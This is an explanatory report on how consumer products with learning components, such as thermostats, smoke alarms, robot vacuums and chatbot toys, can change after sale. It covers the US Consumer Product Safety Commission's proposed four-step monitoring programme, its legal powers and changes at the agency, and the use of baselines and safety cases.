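# Checking that consumer products with learning components stay safe after an update

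## How can a product change after it has been sold?

A consumer product is a manufactured article that people buy for their own use, such as a kettle, a doll or a smoke alarm. Vehicles, medicines and food usually come under other laws. For most of the history of product safety, a product changed after sale only through wear. Products whose software learned its behaviour from data can change in other ways. A thermostat learns a family's routine, a vacuum cleaner receives new software overnight, and a speaker gets its answers from a computer in another country.

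Companies increasingly market products as having AI functions, according to *AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety* (2025), from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked, "When AI/ML learns is the next iteration still safe and reliable?" ML stands for machine learning, in which a system improves from data or experience without anyone explicitly programming the improvement.

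Such products are still a minority in most homes. In a 2023 survey that OPSS (2024) cites, 8% of consumers said they owned a smart washing machine and 4% a smart refrigerator, and many smart appliances do no learning.

### Hazards, functions and models

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the hot plate of an iron or gas escaping from an unlit burner. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Testers have to weigh both, since splashes from a kettle are common but usually minor, while a fire in its wiring is rare but severe. Mahmood Tabaddor of the testing company UL gave the usual formula, severity times probability, in slides from a March 2021 public forum (CPSC, 2021). Tabaddor added that with AI the risk also depends on how many products there are, how closely they are connected and how fast they learn. The number of products matters because every unit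 running the same software has the same faults. A fault that injures one owner in a million each year would almost certainly not appear in a test of a hundred units, but across 440,000 units it would cause an injury about every two years.

A safety function is a function whose failure can directly lead to injury. A smoke detector's alarm is a safety function, unlike its night light.

A learning component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from training on data and can change through further training or replacement. The Nest Learning Thermostat has one. According to OPSS's *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety*, its model learns what temperatures a household likes and programs itself in about a week. An ordinary washing machine has no learning component and runs the same preset cycles throughout its life. A locked model is a learning component that does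 not change in use unless the maker replaces it, such as a security camera's face recogniser that was trained at the factory and stays the same in the home. An updated model is any version of a learning component that differs from the one last assessed, whether the maker sent it or the product learned it. The EU's AI Act covers both locked models and models that change in use, because its definition requires only that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

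It is hard to tell how much harm these products have done so far. In 2024 OPSS looked at a database of press reports kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Of 11,536 AI events, 167 concerned consumer products. Four of those were in Britain, over more than six years, and none involved a household appliance. (The OECD counts both "incidents", which did harm, and "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm. Product engineers use "hazard" more strictly.) The count depends on what journalists notice, and a thermostat whose behaviour has changed unnoticed does not make the news. Even so, the study's case for concern rests more on how such products work than on recorded injuries.

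### What a test on a sample proves

Conventional safety testing starts from a written standard. At the CPSC forum, Deborah Prince of UL said such a standard contains requirements for construction, protection against injury, performance and factory tests, along with markings and instructions. A laboratory then tests some units against the standard. It cannot test them all because many of the tests destroy the unit.

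In the United States, CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011) requires manufacturers of children's products to send an outside laboratory enough samples, "identical in all material respects" to the product on sale, to give a high degree of assurance that the product meets the safety rules. Fewer samples are needed if the factory makes uniform goods. CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification Regarding Representative Samples* (2012) explains what justifies applying the samples' results to untested units. For example, the result for one bicycle handlebar can apply to others if they have the same grade of steel and the same dimensions.

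One commenter on the draft proposed that a sample count as representative if, among other conditions, the maker did not know it to be different from the rest. CPSC refused. It required the samples to be "known to be like" the untested units, on some basis the maker could document, such as materials, process controls or earlier tests. Without that knowledge, CPSC reasoned, a test result covers only the units tested. The distinction seems minor for handlebars but is central for a product that learns, because its maker may know only that nobody has reported a change, and CPSC did not accept that as grounds for treating a sample as representative.

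The same rules require repeat tests, ordinarily at least once a year, or every two or three years if the maker does certain other testing in between. The CPSC text gives the example of a casting die that wears down, so later castings may differ from earlier ones. But the repeat tests sample new production, not toys already sold, because the rules treat the safety of sold toys as settled.

The method therefore assumes that the units are alike when they leave the factory and that they stay that way. Handlebars rust, but slowly and in much the same way, and engineers understand the process well enough to allow for it in the original test. A locked model meets the first assumption better than steel does, since every copy of a file can match the original exactly. The problem is the second assumption. In its summary of the earlier British study, Global Compliance News (2022) notes that the law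 concentrates on compliance when a product goes on the market, which may not be enough if the product can change by itself in the consumer's hands.

### Four routes of change

The most obvious way a product can change is by learning in the home. Suppose a night nurse and a retired couple install identical thermostats. A week later, the thermostats heat at different hours. Neither has received an update, and both can show the same software version, because that number identifies only the program that does the learning, not what it has learned. Often nobody knows in detail what has changed. The owners notice that the house is warm, and the maker knows more only if the thermostats send data back.

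Some products have checks on their own learning. According to OPSS, Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, adapts to small changes in the face between unlocks, but requires the passcode before updating its record after a large change, such as the loss of a full beard. This is sensible, but checking each large change does not by itself limit how far many small ones can add up. Learning also makes accidents harder to investigate. Panellists at the forum told CPSC staff that products which change over time are difficult to evaluate after an incident. The unit being examined may not behave as it did on the day of the incident.

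A change after sale is not necessarily dangerous. Dave Wilson of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, argued at the CPSC forum that a product designed to be safe under human control is likely to be safe under AI control too. Wilson's example was a gas burner. A pilot flame heats a small device called a thermopile, which produces the voltage that holds the gas valve open. If the flame goes out, the voltage falls and the valve shuts, whether a person or software requested the heat. The argument is strong for thermostats, where the learning component only requests heat and a separate mechanism performs the safety function. It is much weaker where software helps perform the safety function itself.

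Nest Protect, a smoke alarm that went on sale in November 2013, had that weakness. It also illustrates a second route, in which the maker sends new software to products already in people's homes. Owners could silence an alert by waving an arm. IEEE Spectrum reported that Nest's laboratory tests, carried out after sales had begun, showed that the alarm's algorithm could mistake other movement nearby for a deliberate wave. People moving about in a fire could therefore silence the alarm by accident. The company acted on 3 April 2014, and the official recall of about 440,000 units, which Time called more of a formality, followed on 21 May.

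According to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), an automatic update switched off the wave feature, so owners did not have to send their alarms back. Nest had received no reports of injuries. The wave detector may not have been a trained model, but the same channel could just as easily deliver a new model, whether good or faulty. With this kind of update, the maker knows exactly what it sent and normally gives it a new version number, but the owner may not know that anything has changed, and the maker may not know which units have the update. Alarms without a connection to the internet and a Nest account did not receive the repair, so for a while two versions were in use under the same product name. CPSC told owners to confirm the repair by opening the app and checking that the button for the feature had gone grey.

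A product can also change when a supplier changes the model it relies on. Many speakers, and the talking toys that run on chatbots, send what they hear to a model on a remote computer and play back the reply. The address they send it to is called an endpoint. OPSS described Amazon's plan to move its Alexa voice assistant to a new large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text. The change concerned a model in the cloud, and the speaker itself could stay the same. Amazon is both maker and supplier in this case, but often they are different companies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that customers have no guarantee that the model behind an endpoint stays the same, and that suppliers often give no notice when they change it.

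In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often the models behind 189 endpoints from ten suppliers changed, querying each endpoint every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages from before and after a given moment and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. Suppliers typically offer version-pinned endpoints, whose names indicate that the model will not change, but the findings suggest that a maker should not take the name as proof.

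A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays accurate. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sampled answers to a fixed set of prompts from several companies hosting the same model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025 nearly every sample from one host, DeepInfra, registered as a change, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable throughout. A month later another host, Parasail, confirmed that a change the monitor had flagged came from switching hardware providers after a machine failed. The model's version number does not record such a switch. Both teams detected differences, not necessarily harmful ones, and a slight shift in probabilities may never alter a word that a child hears from a toy. The toy's maker cannot know whether a change is harmful until somebody tests for it.

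The last route, drift, needs no change to the product. Drift is a change over time in the data or surroundings that a model meets, and it can make an unchanged model less reliable. OPSS describes the result as a decline in performance when a model works in a changing environment with unfamiliar data. For example, a camera that learned to tell people from pets may make more mistakes after its owners buy a very large dog, move the sofa and hang a mirror in the hall. The camera's files and version number are the same as on the day of the test, so nobody will discover the problem unless someone measures how often the camera is wrong. Locking a model does not protect against drift and may make its effects worse, since a locked model cannot adjust. The usual remedy, which industry representatives recommended to OPSS, is for the maker to send a new model over the internet, which may bring risks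 of its own.

### Safe, reliable, and as safe as before

The CPSC staff's question combines three questions. A product is safe if its risks are acceptable for a stated use, and reliable if it does its job each time over the period its owner expects. A heater that reaches a dangerous temperature every evening is reliable but unsafe, while one that often fails to light is unreliable but fairly harmless, apart from leaving the room cold. In her slides at the CPSC forum, Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology listed "safe" and "reliable" as separate building blocks of trustworthy AI. But when a product's job is to keep people safe, as a smoke alarm's is, being unreliable also makes it unsafe.

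To tell whether a product is still as safe as before, a tester needs a baseline, meaning a record of how the assessed version behaved. Uptime and response speed do not provide one, because, as Leshin and colleagues point out, an endpoint can answer promptly and never go down while the content of its answers shifts. They warn that if a model changes silently, earlier safety checks may no longer apply to it. The new model is not necessarily dangerous, but the maker's test results are for a model that its customers no longer use.

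The comparison also doesn't establish whether the product is safe. Suppose a standard allows a smoke alarm to miss at most 5 test fires in 1,000. If the old model missed 1 and the updated model misses 3, the alarm has become less safe but still meets the standard. An update that reduces the misses from 12 to 8 makes the alarm safer, but the alarm still fails the standard and should not be on sale.

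## What did the US product safety regulator propose?

In a May 2021 report, CPSC staff proposed a four-step programme for checking whether a product is still safe after it has learned. An investigator would screen the product for AI components, assess what those components do and analyse the hazards they might create. The last step was to "monitor/measure product transformation to pre-established parameters", which means tracking how the product changes and comparing the results with values fixed beforehand.

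Screening, assessment and hazard analysis would suit almost any unfamiliar technology. An engineer examining the first microwave ovens would also have wanted to know which products had the new part, what it did and how it might hurt someone. Only the monitoring step concerns products that change after an assessment. The staff had a method for screening and spent several paragraphs on how an investigator might assess functions and hazards, but they gave monitoring little more than a line in each of two lists.

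The proposal had no official force, so a toy maker could have ignored its four steps without breaking any rule. Every page of the report carries a notice that the Commission had not reviewed or accepted it. CPSC's commissioners, not its staff, make the agency's rules by vote. The staff planned to submit individual projects to the commissioners later, through the agency's annual operating plans.

### Where the four steps came from

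The programme was older than the report. In December 2020 CPSC (2020) announced a public forum on AI in consumer products, to discuss how best to guide manufacturers and importers and how to test such products for safety. The notice set aside ethics, security and privacy, which other bodies were already exploring, and listed what the staff wanted to know under headings that all begin with the same letter. A law firm's summary, Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC Digs In on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the questions for impact and iteration. The four phases match the four steps of the later report:

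| Phase | Question before the forum | Step in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Does the product have AI or machine-learning components? | Screen products for these components |
| Implications | What can the components do? | Assess their functions and features |
| Impact | Do they affect the product's safety? | Analyse potential hazards |
| Iteration | When does the product change, and does the change affect safety? | Monitor and measure the change against pre-established parameters |

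The question about iteration became harder to answer over time. General research could answer it in its early form. For example, researchers might find that learning thermostats change most in their first week and that the changes rarely matter for safety. By May 2021 the staff were asking whether "the next iteration" is still safe and reliable, and to answer that, someone has to judge a particular version of a particular product.

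CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2020) shows that all four commissioners who voted approved the notice announcing the forum. Their vote did not endorse any method that came out of the forum.

More than 200 people attended the forum, held online on 2 March 2021. One panel discussed the four phases in turn. Gil Alterovitz, director of the National Artificial Intelligence Institute at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, spoke on iteration and began with an OpenAI experiment in which software agents played hide-and-seek. The game started normally, but the players' tactics kept changing until, unexpectedly, the seekers could never find the hiders. Alterovitz used the example to argue that a system that keeps learning can start behaving in ways nobody planned if it isn't monitored regularly.

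The slides in CPSC's record of the forum then divide the work on iteration into four tasks: qualify, quantify, monitor and measure. The slides are terse, but the example of a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate what these might mean. To qualify it, a tester would record how it behaves when new, as a baseline. To quantify, the tester would choose reference points for judging later behaviour, such as how far from the top of a staircase it should stop. To monitor, the tester would follow the machine through its later versions. To measure, the tester would grade how much each change adds to the chance of an accident, which the slide calls "the potential for safety mishap".

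Alterovitz used the same verbs in a medical case study, a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed for medical software that learns. Until then the FDA had approved only locked models. Under the proposal, a maker would submit a predetermined change control plan before sale, listing the changes it may make later and how it will test each one. The verbs have much more definite meanings here. "Quantify" means the FDA reviews the plan along with the product, "monitor" means it reviews again any change that goes beyond the plan, and "measure" means the maker reports its updates and the software's performance. Each verb has someone responsible for the work and usually a document that records it. The version for consumer products kept the verbs but didn't specify who would do the work or what documents they would produce.

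Another speaker on the panel, Swathi Young, chief technology officer of Integrity Management Services, made a more practical proposal. Someone would assess or declare a product's AI functions, then a tester would check inputs against outputs and issue a certificate, which would need renewal on updates or after a period of time. Combining the two is sensible, because renewal on updates would cover a new model sent by the maker, while a time limit would also cover a thermostat whose behaviour had changed through learning, without any update. The May report does not take up the idea.

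### How to tell whether a product contains AI

Screening had received much more work by then. In late 2020 four undergraduates at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts designed a screening method, with the agency as their sponsor. They interviewed eight AI experts and ten CPSC employees and collected 34 replies to a survey of the agency's staff, most of whom thought that AI was already in the products they dealt with or soon would be. In their report for CPSC the students concluded that a product is "AI capable" if it has all of four components:

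- a data source, usually a sensor such as a microphone or thermometer;
- an algorithm that makes decisions;
- a processor to run it;
- a connection that carries information between the parts, which can be the internet or just the wiring inside the case.

To be capable of machine learning, a product must also monitor its own outputs, measure differences between them and build a model from which it can improve. The students gave the example of a bakery that learns to make better cookies by observing each batch, working out which batches were better, and modeling how the baking led to the result.

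They turned each list into a decision tree, a chart of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A product that lacks any component on the list is ruled out. They then applied the trees to three household products.

The first was a smoke detector. It has a sensor that samples the air, a processor, an algorithm that decides when to sound the alarm, and wiring between them. The students concluded that a smoke detector is AI capable, although a basic one only compares a reading with a fixed threshold. Nobody trained it on data, and it will make the same decision in eight years unless dust or an ageing sensor affects its readings.

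The problem is the test for an algorithm, which is too simple. To separate AI from simple automation, such as a light on a timer, the students suggested checking whether the code uses "if" statements, though they admitted that this was "somewhat of a simplification". Practically all software contains "if" statements, including a pocket calculator's, which needs one to prevent division by zero. Meanwhile, the trained part of a modern face recogniser consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and what it has learned is stored in millions of numbers. Such a product would pass the test only because of the ordinary code around the model. CPSC staff nevertheless used the idea in their report, describing AI as technologies with "if/then/else" processes, a page away from a much better definition that they had taken from a 2021 statute.

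The second product, a standard refrigerator, failed both trees. The students considered only its light, which comes on when opening the door releases a switch that closes a circuit, so no algorithm analyses any data. But refrigerators also keep food cold, and the students' own table of components lists a refrigerator's regulator as a use for a temperature sensor. If an electronic controller reads the temperature and starts the compressor when the inside gets too warm, the refrigerator has the same four components as the smoke detector and should get the same answer. The result therefore depends on which part of the appliance the investigator considers.

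The students' example of machine learning was a robot vacuum that records where objects are, compares the room with what it found on earlier visits and builds a model for finding its way. They reasoned partly backwards, inferring that the vacuum must have the components of learning because its behaviour changes over time. This is poor logic for a checklist of components, but watching behaviour is quite a good idea for an investigator, who can do it without opening the vacuum's software. In their report for CPSC, the students acknowledged that the agency has difficulty getting software from manufacturers and may lack the resources to analyse it. They recommended sorting products by what the AI does, such as navigation or automatic braking, and judging the AI from the product's behaviour.

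The trees work less well for a talking toy. Suppose a toy bear with a microphone, a small processor and a Wi-Fi connection records a child's question, sends it to a chatbot on a supplier's computer in a data centre and plays back the answer. The relevant algorithm is not in the bear, but the students' account of connected products includes such remote processing, so the bear presumably counts as AI capable.

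Whether the bear is capable of machine learning depends on its memory. If it keeps notes about the child, such as a name, a favourite dinosaur and a fear of the cellar, and uses them in later conversations, its behaviour changes over time as the vacuum's does. If every conversation starts fresh, the bear does not monitor, measure or model anything. An investigator would then classify it as a product that does not learn, and might reasonably conclude that there was nothing to monitor. Yet the supplier can replace the chatbot overnight, and the endpoint measurements by Chauvin and colleagues suggest that such changes are fairly common. A replacement could make the bear behave very differently with the child, even though the bear itself has learned nothing.

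A security camera with a locked face recogniser has a similar problem. It does not learn in the home, so the trees classify it with the smoke detector, even though the maker can send it a new model at any time.

A first screen should be generous, because looking at a harmless smoke detector wastes only an afternoon, whereas a dangerous product that the screen misses may get no further attention. The AI tree is generous, but it passes almost anything with a sensor and a chip, including an electric toothbrush that slows down when its owner presses too hard, so the result gives an investigator very little information. The machine-learning tree would be more useful for identifying products that need monitoring, but it is too strict, since it misses changes that come from the maker or a supplier.

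Both trees also concern what a product could do. It would be more useful to ask two questions about what it does: was any of its behaviour learned from data, and who or what can change that behaviour after sale? A maker should be able to answer both without sharing any code, although it may have to ask its supplier about the second.

Finally, the students intended their method for use after something had gone wrong. They reasoned that if a product caused a hazard and no physical part explained it, AI might be present, and the investigator should run the screen. That suits an accident investigation, but monitoring has to start earlier, because once a product has changed, it may be too late to record how it behaved when new.

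### Which parameters, measured how, and by whom?

The staff did not name a parameter for any product. For a robot vacuum, candidates might include how reliably it stops at the top of a staircase and how hot its battery gets. For a smoke alarm, obvious ones are how quickly it detects different kinds of fire and how often shower steam sets it off. Traditional standards often avoid this choice by testing the worst case, such as a kettle that has boiled dry. At the 2021 forum, Mahmood Tabaddor of UL listed the lack of a worst case for standards testing among the practical concerns about AI. A tester who does not know which situation is worst for a model has to choose the parameters some other way.

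It is also unclear whether the parameters should describe how much a product has changed or how dangerous it has become. The staff wanted to know "if, and to what extent" the technology transforms the product or its use, but the size of a change doesn't show how dangerous it is. A thermostat that has adapted to a night nurse's shifts behaves very differently from a new one without harming anyone. A smoke alarm that has become slightly slower to react has barely changed, but the delay could be deadly.

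Alterovitz's slides proposed an index for the monitoring and measuring. An index combines several measurements into one number, which is convenient but can hide the result that matters. Suppose a smoke alarm gets marks out of 100 on ten tests, and the index is their average. If an update lowers its mark for detecting fires by nine points but raises its marks on the other nine tests, such as battery life and voice clarity, by one point each, the average stays the same. An index for safety would need a separate minimum for each safety function, and the slides do not mention such minimums.

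A laboratory can test a new version that the maker sends to every unit. But it can't learn much about thermostats that have spent a year in other people's homes by testing its own, because each of those has learned something different. Measuring in the home requires data from the product, which normally only the maker or its supplier receives.

The maker is therefore the natural candidate to do the measuring, with CPSC checking the results, but the staff report does not assign the job to anyone. CPSC staff expected to have too few colleagues with expertise in software, particularly AI. They hoped to develop checklists and tools for investigators, work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and above all help industry write voluntary standards.

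The staff's list of relevant standards includes UL 5500, on remote software updates, and UL 4600, under which makers of autonomous products argue and document their case for safety. It also includes an international standard for encoding the characters of the world's writing systems, which has no obvious connection with consumer product safety. The staff probably meant the AI committee of the same standards organisation, whose manager had spoken at the forum.

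Eight months later, in January 2022, the agency was still looking for a method and announced a second forum for 31 March, this time on testing and evaluation (CPSC, 2022). The notice raised the possibility that tests already existed for evaluating "changes to products after purchase", and described the need to establish "an adequate methodology" for deciding whether AI contributes to an unreasonable risk of injury. The commissioners approved the notice by four votes to none, but this was again only a vote on an announcement.

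The plan for that forum reused the Worcester students' lists. It called for testers to examine the four components of AI separately. The students had treated monitoring, measuring and modelling as things a learning product does, but the plan made them things a tester does to the whole product. This is a better use for them, since a tester can monitor a toy bear that talks through a remote chatbot whether or not the bear itself learns.

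CPSC's chief technologist followed with a second staff report on 24 August 2022. According to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Report Outlines Steps for AI/ML Safety Reviews* (2022), the technologist kept the four steps and urged the commissioners to consider them for the next year's operating plan. The technologist also proposed examining the product's functions, the wider system in which the AI works, and the system's input data, outputs and surroundings. Examining the data and surroundings could help investigators notice drift.

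The monitoring step was also reworded, and its purpose was now to determine whether and when AI "evolves beyond safe parameters". In 2021 the parameters were "pre-established", so a maker had to choose them in advance but could choose unsafe ones. The new wording calls for safe parameters but would let a maker choose them after seeing the results. A workable rule needs safe limits, meaning bounds fixed in advance that the product's behaviour must not cross, however its model changes. One such limit would be "The vacuum must stop at least five centimetres from any drop". The model could then keep learning about the living room, as long as every version kept to that limit. The steps that Product Safety Letter quoted contain no such limits, and no test for whether a product has crossed them.

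### What the law allows

CPSC would not need a new law to act against a dangerous product that contains AI. The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines a consumer product as any article, "or component part thereof", made or sold for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise, with exceptions such as cars, food and medical devices. The definition does not depend on how the article works, so a smoke alarm with a neural network is still a consumer product.

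The 2021 staff report took the same view. No statute directs or authorises CPSC to regulate AI specifically, but products that contain AI fall under its ordinary powers. The agency can set safety standards, ban hazardous products, go to court over an imminent hazard, and require companies to notify owners and to repair, replace or refund a product. The Nest Protect recall was carried out by an automatic update and needed no special law on software.

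These powers mostly apply once CPSC can identify a defect. CPSC requires outside testing for children's products, but unlike the FDA, which must approve many medical devices before they go on sale, it has no general power to approve products in advance. This limits how much it can borrow from the FDA. A medical device maker has a strong reason to submit a change control plan, because approval may depend on it. A vacuum maker needs no such approval, so CPSC would have to write change control plans into a safety standard or persuade the industry to adopt them voluntarily.

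The Act's wording also fits some AI products awkwardly. It defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A toy bear that tells a child how to light the stove could plausibly create such a risk. A bear that discourages a child from making friends fits the definition less clearly, at least before any illness appears. At the 2021 forum, law students from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, speaking on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, listed developmental risks to children alongside direct risks to their safety. It is also not obvious that a model on a supplier's computer is a "component part" of the toy, although the toy can hardly work without it.

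At the CES electronics show in January 2024, Rachel Nemeth of the Consumer Technology Association pointed out to CPSC's chair, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, that the agency's statute dated from 1972 and had last changed in 2008, according to ETCentric's *CES* (2024). (The official text includes amendments up to December 2022, so Nemeth may have meant the last major revision.) Hoehn-Saric replied that the agency was doing "a lot of good work with the statute we have" but was changing how it operated, and that machine learning and AI came up often in its discussions.

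### What became of the programme

Sixteen months later, in May 2025, President Trump fired three of the agency's commissioners, Hoehn-Saric, Mary Boyle and Richard Trumka Jr. The 1972 Act allows the president to remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. A federal court in Maryland briefly reinstated all three, but in September 2026 an appeals court held that the constitution gave the president authority to dismiss them, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). The Maryland judge closed the case on 30 November, citing that decision and a June Supreme Court ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, the same publication reported in *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

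A fourth commissioner resigned soon after the firings. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Modernizes with AI, Raising New Compliance Risks* noted that this left only the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, who had voted for the first AI forum in 2020. The Act provides for five commissioners and normally requires three for a quorum. Two are enough if only three are serving, or for six months if only two are serving, but the Act makes no provision for one. Under the Act's terms, then, the Commission could not have adopted the four steps while Feldman served alone, even if the staff had finished them.

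CPSC regained its quorum on 8 September 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions, who had taken office in August (*U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reported that some former staff feared the agency was weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. In October, however, CPSC publicised a report in which its own Inspector General recognised progress in leadership and management. Both may be right, since a better-managed agency can still have too few people to test products such as robot vacuums.

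Meanwhile CPSC's interest in AI had shifted from the products it regulates to its own work. There were signs of this in March 2025, before the firings, when *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act* (Boyle, 2025) welcomed a bill that would have the agency run a pilot programme using AI to find dangerous products. That August, Feldman and the executive director at the time, Lorenze, presented an agenda built around the same idea. Retail & Consumer Products Law's *CPSC Signals Shift to AI Driven Product Safety Oversight* (2025) described plans to search social media and online reviews for patterns of injury, so that the agency would depend less on complaints and companies' own reports. This could help with products that change after sale, since owners may complain online about a vacuum that has started falling down the stairs long before anyone files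 a report. But the agency would still find the problem only after the falls had begun, and Morrison Foerster warned that misinformation and automated accounts could lead to false alarms.

Lorenze signed an AI strategy for the agency on 25 August 2026, two weeks before becoming a commissioner. Like the 2021 report, it is a staff document that the Commission has not approved. It covers tools for tasks such as screening imports, summarising injury data and helping programmers write code. It does not include the four steps or any plan for learning components in consumer products.

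The strategy does, however, contain rules for software that changes. For AI systems that count as high-impact under federal criteria, CPSC requires testing before deployment and throughout operation, with a record of the results. The agency must also have procedures for returning to an earlier version or suspending the system if performance declines. These rules apply only to CPSC's own systems, though a maker of smoke alarms could adopt much the same rules for its updates.

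## What should be settled before the first sale?

A maker needs a baseline from before the first sale to compare with later versions, because its supplier may retire the original model. The maker also needs to know how changes could make the product dangerous, which homes and users the product suits, and what it must never do.

### Hazards that arrive with later versions

Engineers who analyse the hazards of an ordinary vacuum cleaner consider the existing machine, its likely misuse and its wear. Makers who sell in the EU are legally required to assess such risks. If the vacuum learns, the engineers also have to consider future versions of it.

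The 2021 OPSS study attributes the added hazards of AI to four characteristics: AI needs a lot of good data, its workings are hard to inspect, it can change over time, and it acts without a person's control. In the 2024 update, OPSS concluded that physical hazards come mainly from products that do not behave as their makers intended. One example is a cleaning robot that was trained in rooms without open stairs and is then used in a house that has them. Poor security can also lead to injury, such as when an attacker turns on a smart oven while the owner is out. Software that is hard to inspect is less likely to hurt anyone directly, but it makes accidents harder to explain.

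The hazard in the staircase example could arise because the owner moved house, even if the robot itself had not changed. A useful analysis therefore covers how each kind of change could affect each hazard. The robot could learn a route along the top step, or an update could make it faster. A supplier could also replace the cloud model that interprets spoken commands, so that "do the landing" sends the robot somewhere new.

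Replacing a part in the factory can also affect safety. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, have published a technical report on AI in safety systems, TR 5469. India adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report recommends looking for sources of drift during the risk analysis, and one of its examples is a replacement sensor that works at a slightly different voltage. A purchasing department might consider the two sensors equivalent, but the model learned from the old sensor's readings and may be less accurate with the new one.

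The analysis should also cover what the learning component does for safety. The 2021 OPSS study describes LG refrigerators that warn of misuse or malfunction, and a patent for headphones that would alert the wearer to a speeding car. Software that predicts when a part will fail can prompt a repair before anyone gets hurt. But people come to depend on such help. Someone who trusts the headphones may stop looking before crossing the road, and if an update then makes the headphones miss quiet electric cars, that person is in more danger than with ordinary headphones. The maker should treat the warning as a safety function from the start, even if it is advertised as a convenience.

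It is unclear how many makers do any of this. Industry representatives told the OPSS researchers in 2021 that they seek updated certification when an update adds functions or changes a product's risks, and that their products had not changed much after sale. But they were describing their own products, and three years later OPSS still found little public information on what makers do about AI risks. One interviewee in the first study said that some manufacturers build in pre-trained systems without seeing the training data or the model's details. Such a manufacturer cannot do the analysis alone, so it should at least make advance notice of changes a condition of buying the model.

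### The stated conditions and the baseline

A test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the full range of conditions a product can handle. In her slides in CPSC's record of the 2021 forum, Deborah Prince calls for an "exhaustive list" of these conditions and asks what should happen when a product is outside them.

An exhaustive list of conditions is realistic for a warehouse but hardly for a home, where a toddler may put a saucepan on the vacuum. It is more practical to choose conditions the product can detect. For example, a security camera that has learned from too few pictures of dark rooms may fail to recognise objects in poor light. Its maker could state a minimum light level, have the camera measure it, and warn the owner when the room is too dark. A promise that the camera works in "normal domestic lighting"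 would not help the owner or a tester.

The baseline should then record the product's behaviour under those conditions for every hazard in the analysis, including hazards that no planned update is meant to address. In conventional software, engineers can usually give each risk its own countermeasure and test it separately. TR 5469 explains that this does not work for a trained model, because examples added to deal with one risk can change how the model handles others. If a maker retrains its vacuum to avoid cables, it has to check again that the vacuum avoids pets.

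Even an unchanged vacuum will not stop at exactly the same distance from a staircase twice. In a draft on governing robots, Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, therefore define the baseline as a region instead of a single point. Let B be the set of states that the assessment accepted and S(t) the state of the robot at time t. The robot's distance from its baseline is

$$\Delta(t) = \inf_{b \in B} \lVert S(t) - b \rVert$$

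which is the distance from S(t) to the nearest point of B. It is zero as long as the robot stays inside the region.

Suppose the assessed vacuum stopped between 7 and 10 centimetres from a drop. A later version that stops at 8 centimetres is within this baseline, while one that stops at 6 is outside it. The version that stops at 6 is not necessarily unsafe, because the safe limit might be 5 centimetres. A maker needs the baseline to detect changes early and the limit to judge whether they are acceptable.

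A real product has many such measurements, and those in different units, such as centimetres and degrees, can't sensibly be added together. Eide and Holt acknowledge that in practice Δ is a collection of measurable stand-ins, not one number. They want the maker to decide before the first sale what to measure, how often, and which readings should trigger a full test. They also treat a change in the surroundings differently from a change in the robot. If the home no longer resembles the conditions of the assessment, the baseline is no longer a valid comparison, so the remedy is a new assessment or a revised list of conditions.

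### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires one. The maker states claims specific enough to be proved false, presents evidence, and argues that the evidence supports each claim. The argument is needed because test results alone do not explain why they make a product safe.

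According to the UL slides in CPSC's record, a maker that uses machine learning must describe how it trained the model, define measures of performance, and connect those measures to the argument that performance is acceptable. The standard also lists things to consider and common pitfalls, such as overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse in real use. An independent assessor then checks the safety case, although *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, notes that the assessor need not come from outside the company.

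A much shortened case for a robot vacuum might look like this, with a last column for the changes that would reopen each claim:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not fall down stairs | A separate circuit stops the wheels at a drop, whatever route the model chooses | Stopping tests at top speed on several floors | Higher speed, a new sensor, a heavier machine |
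| Its battery does not catch fire | A thermal switch cuts the power before the battery gets too hot | Tests with a blocked fan and a faulty charger | A new battery, charger or switch |
| It does not run into a crawling baby | The model recognises people on the floor and steers away | Trials with dummies in different clothes, positions and light | Any new model |

The slides recommend that makers revalidate functions that keep learning, by updating and reassessing the safety case "after a sufficiently large change", without defining "sufficiently large". The table suggests that, in most cases, a change is large enough if the evidence no longer supports a claim. By that test, swapping a cheap sensor can matter more than replacing the whole navigation model.

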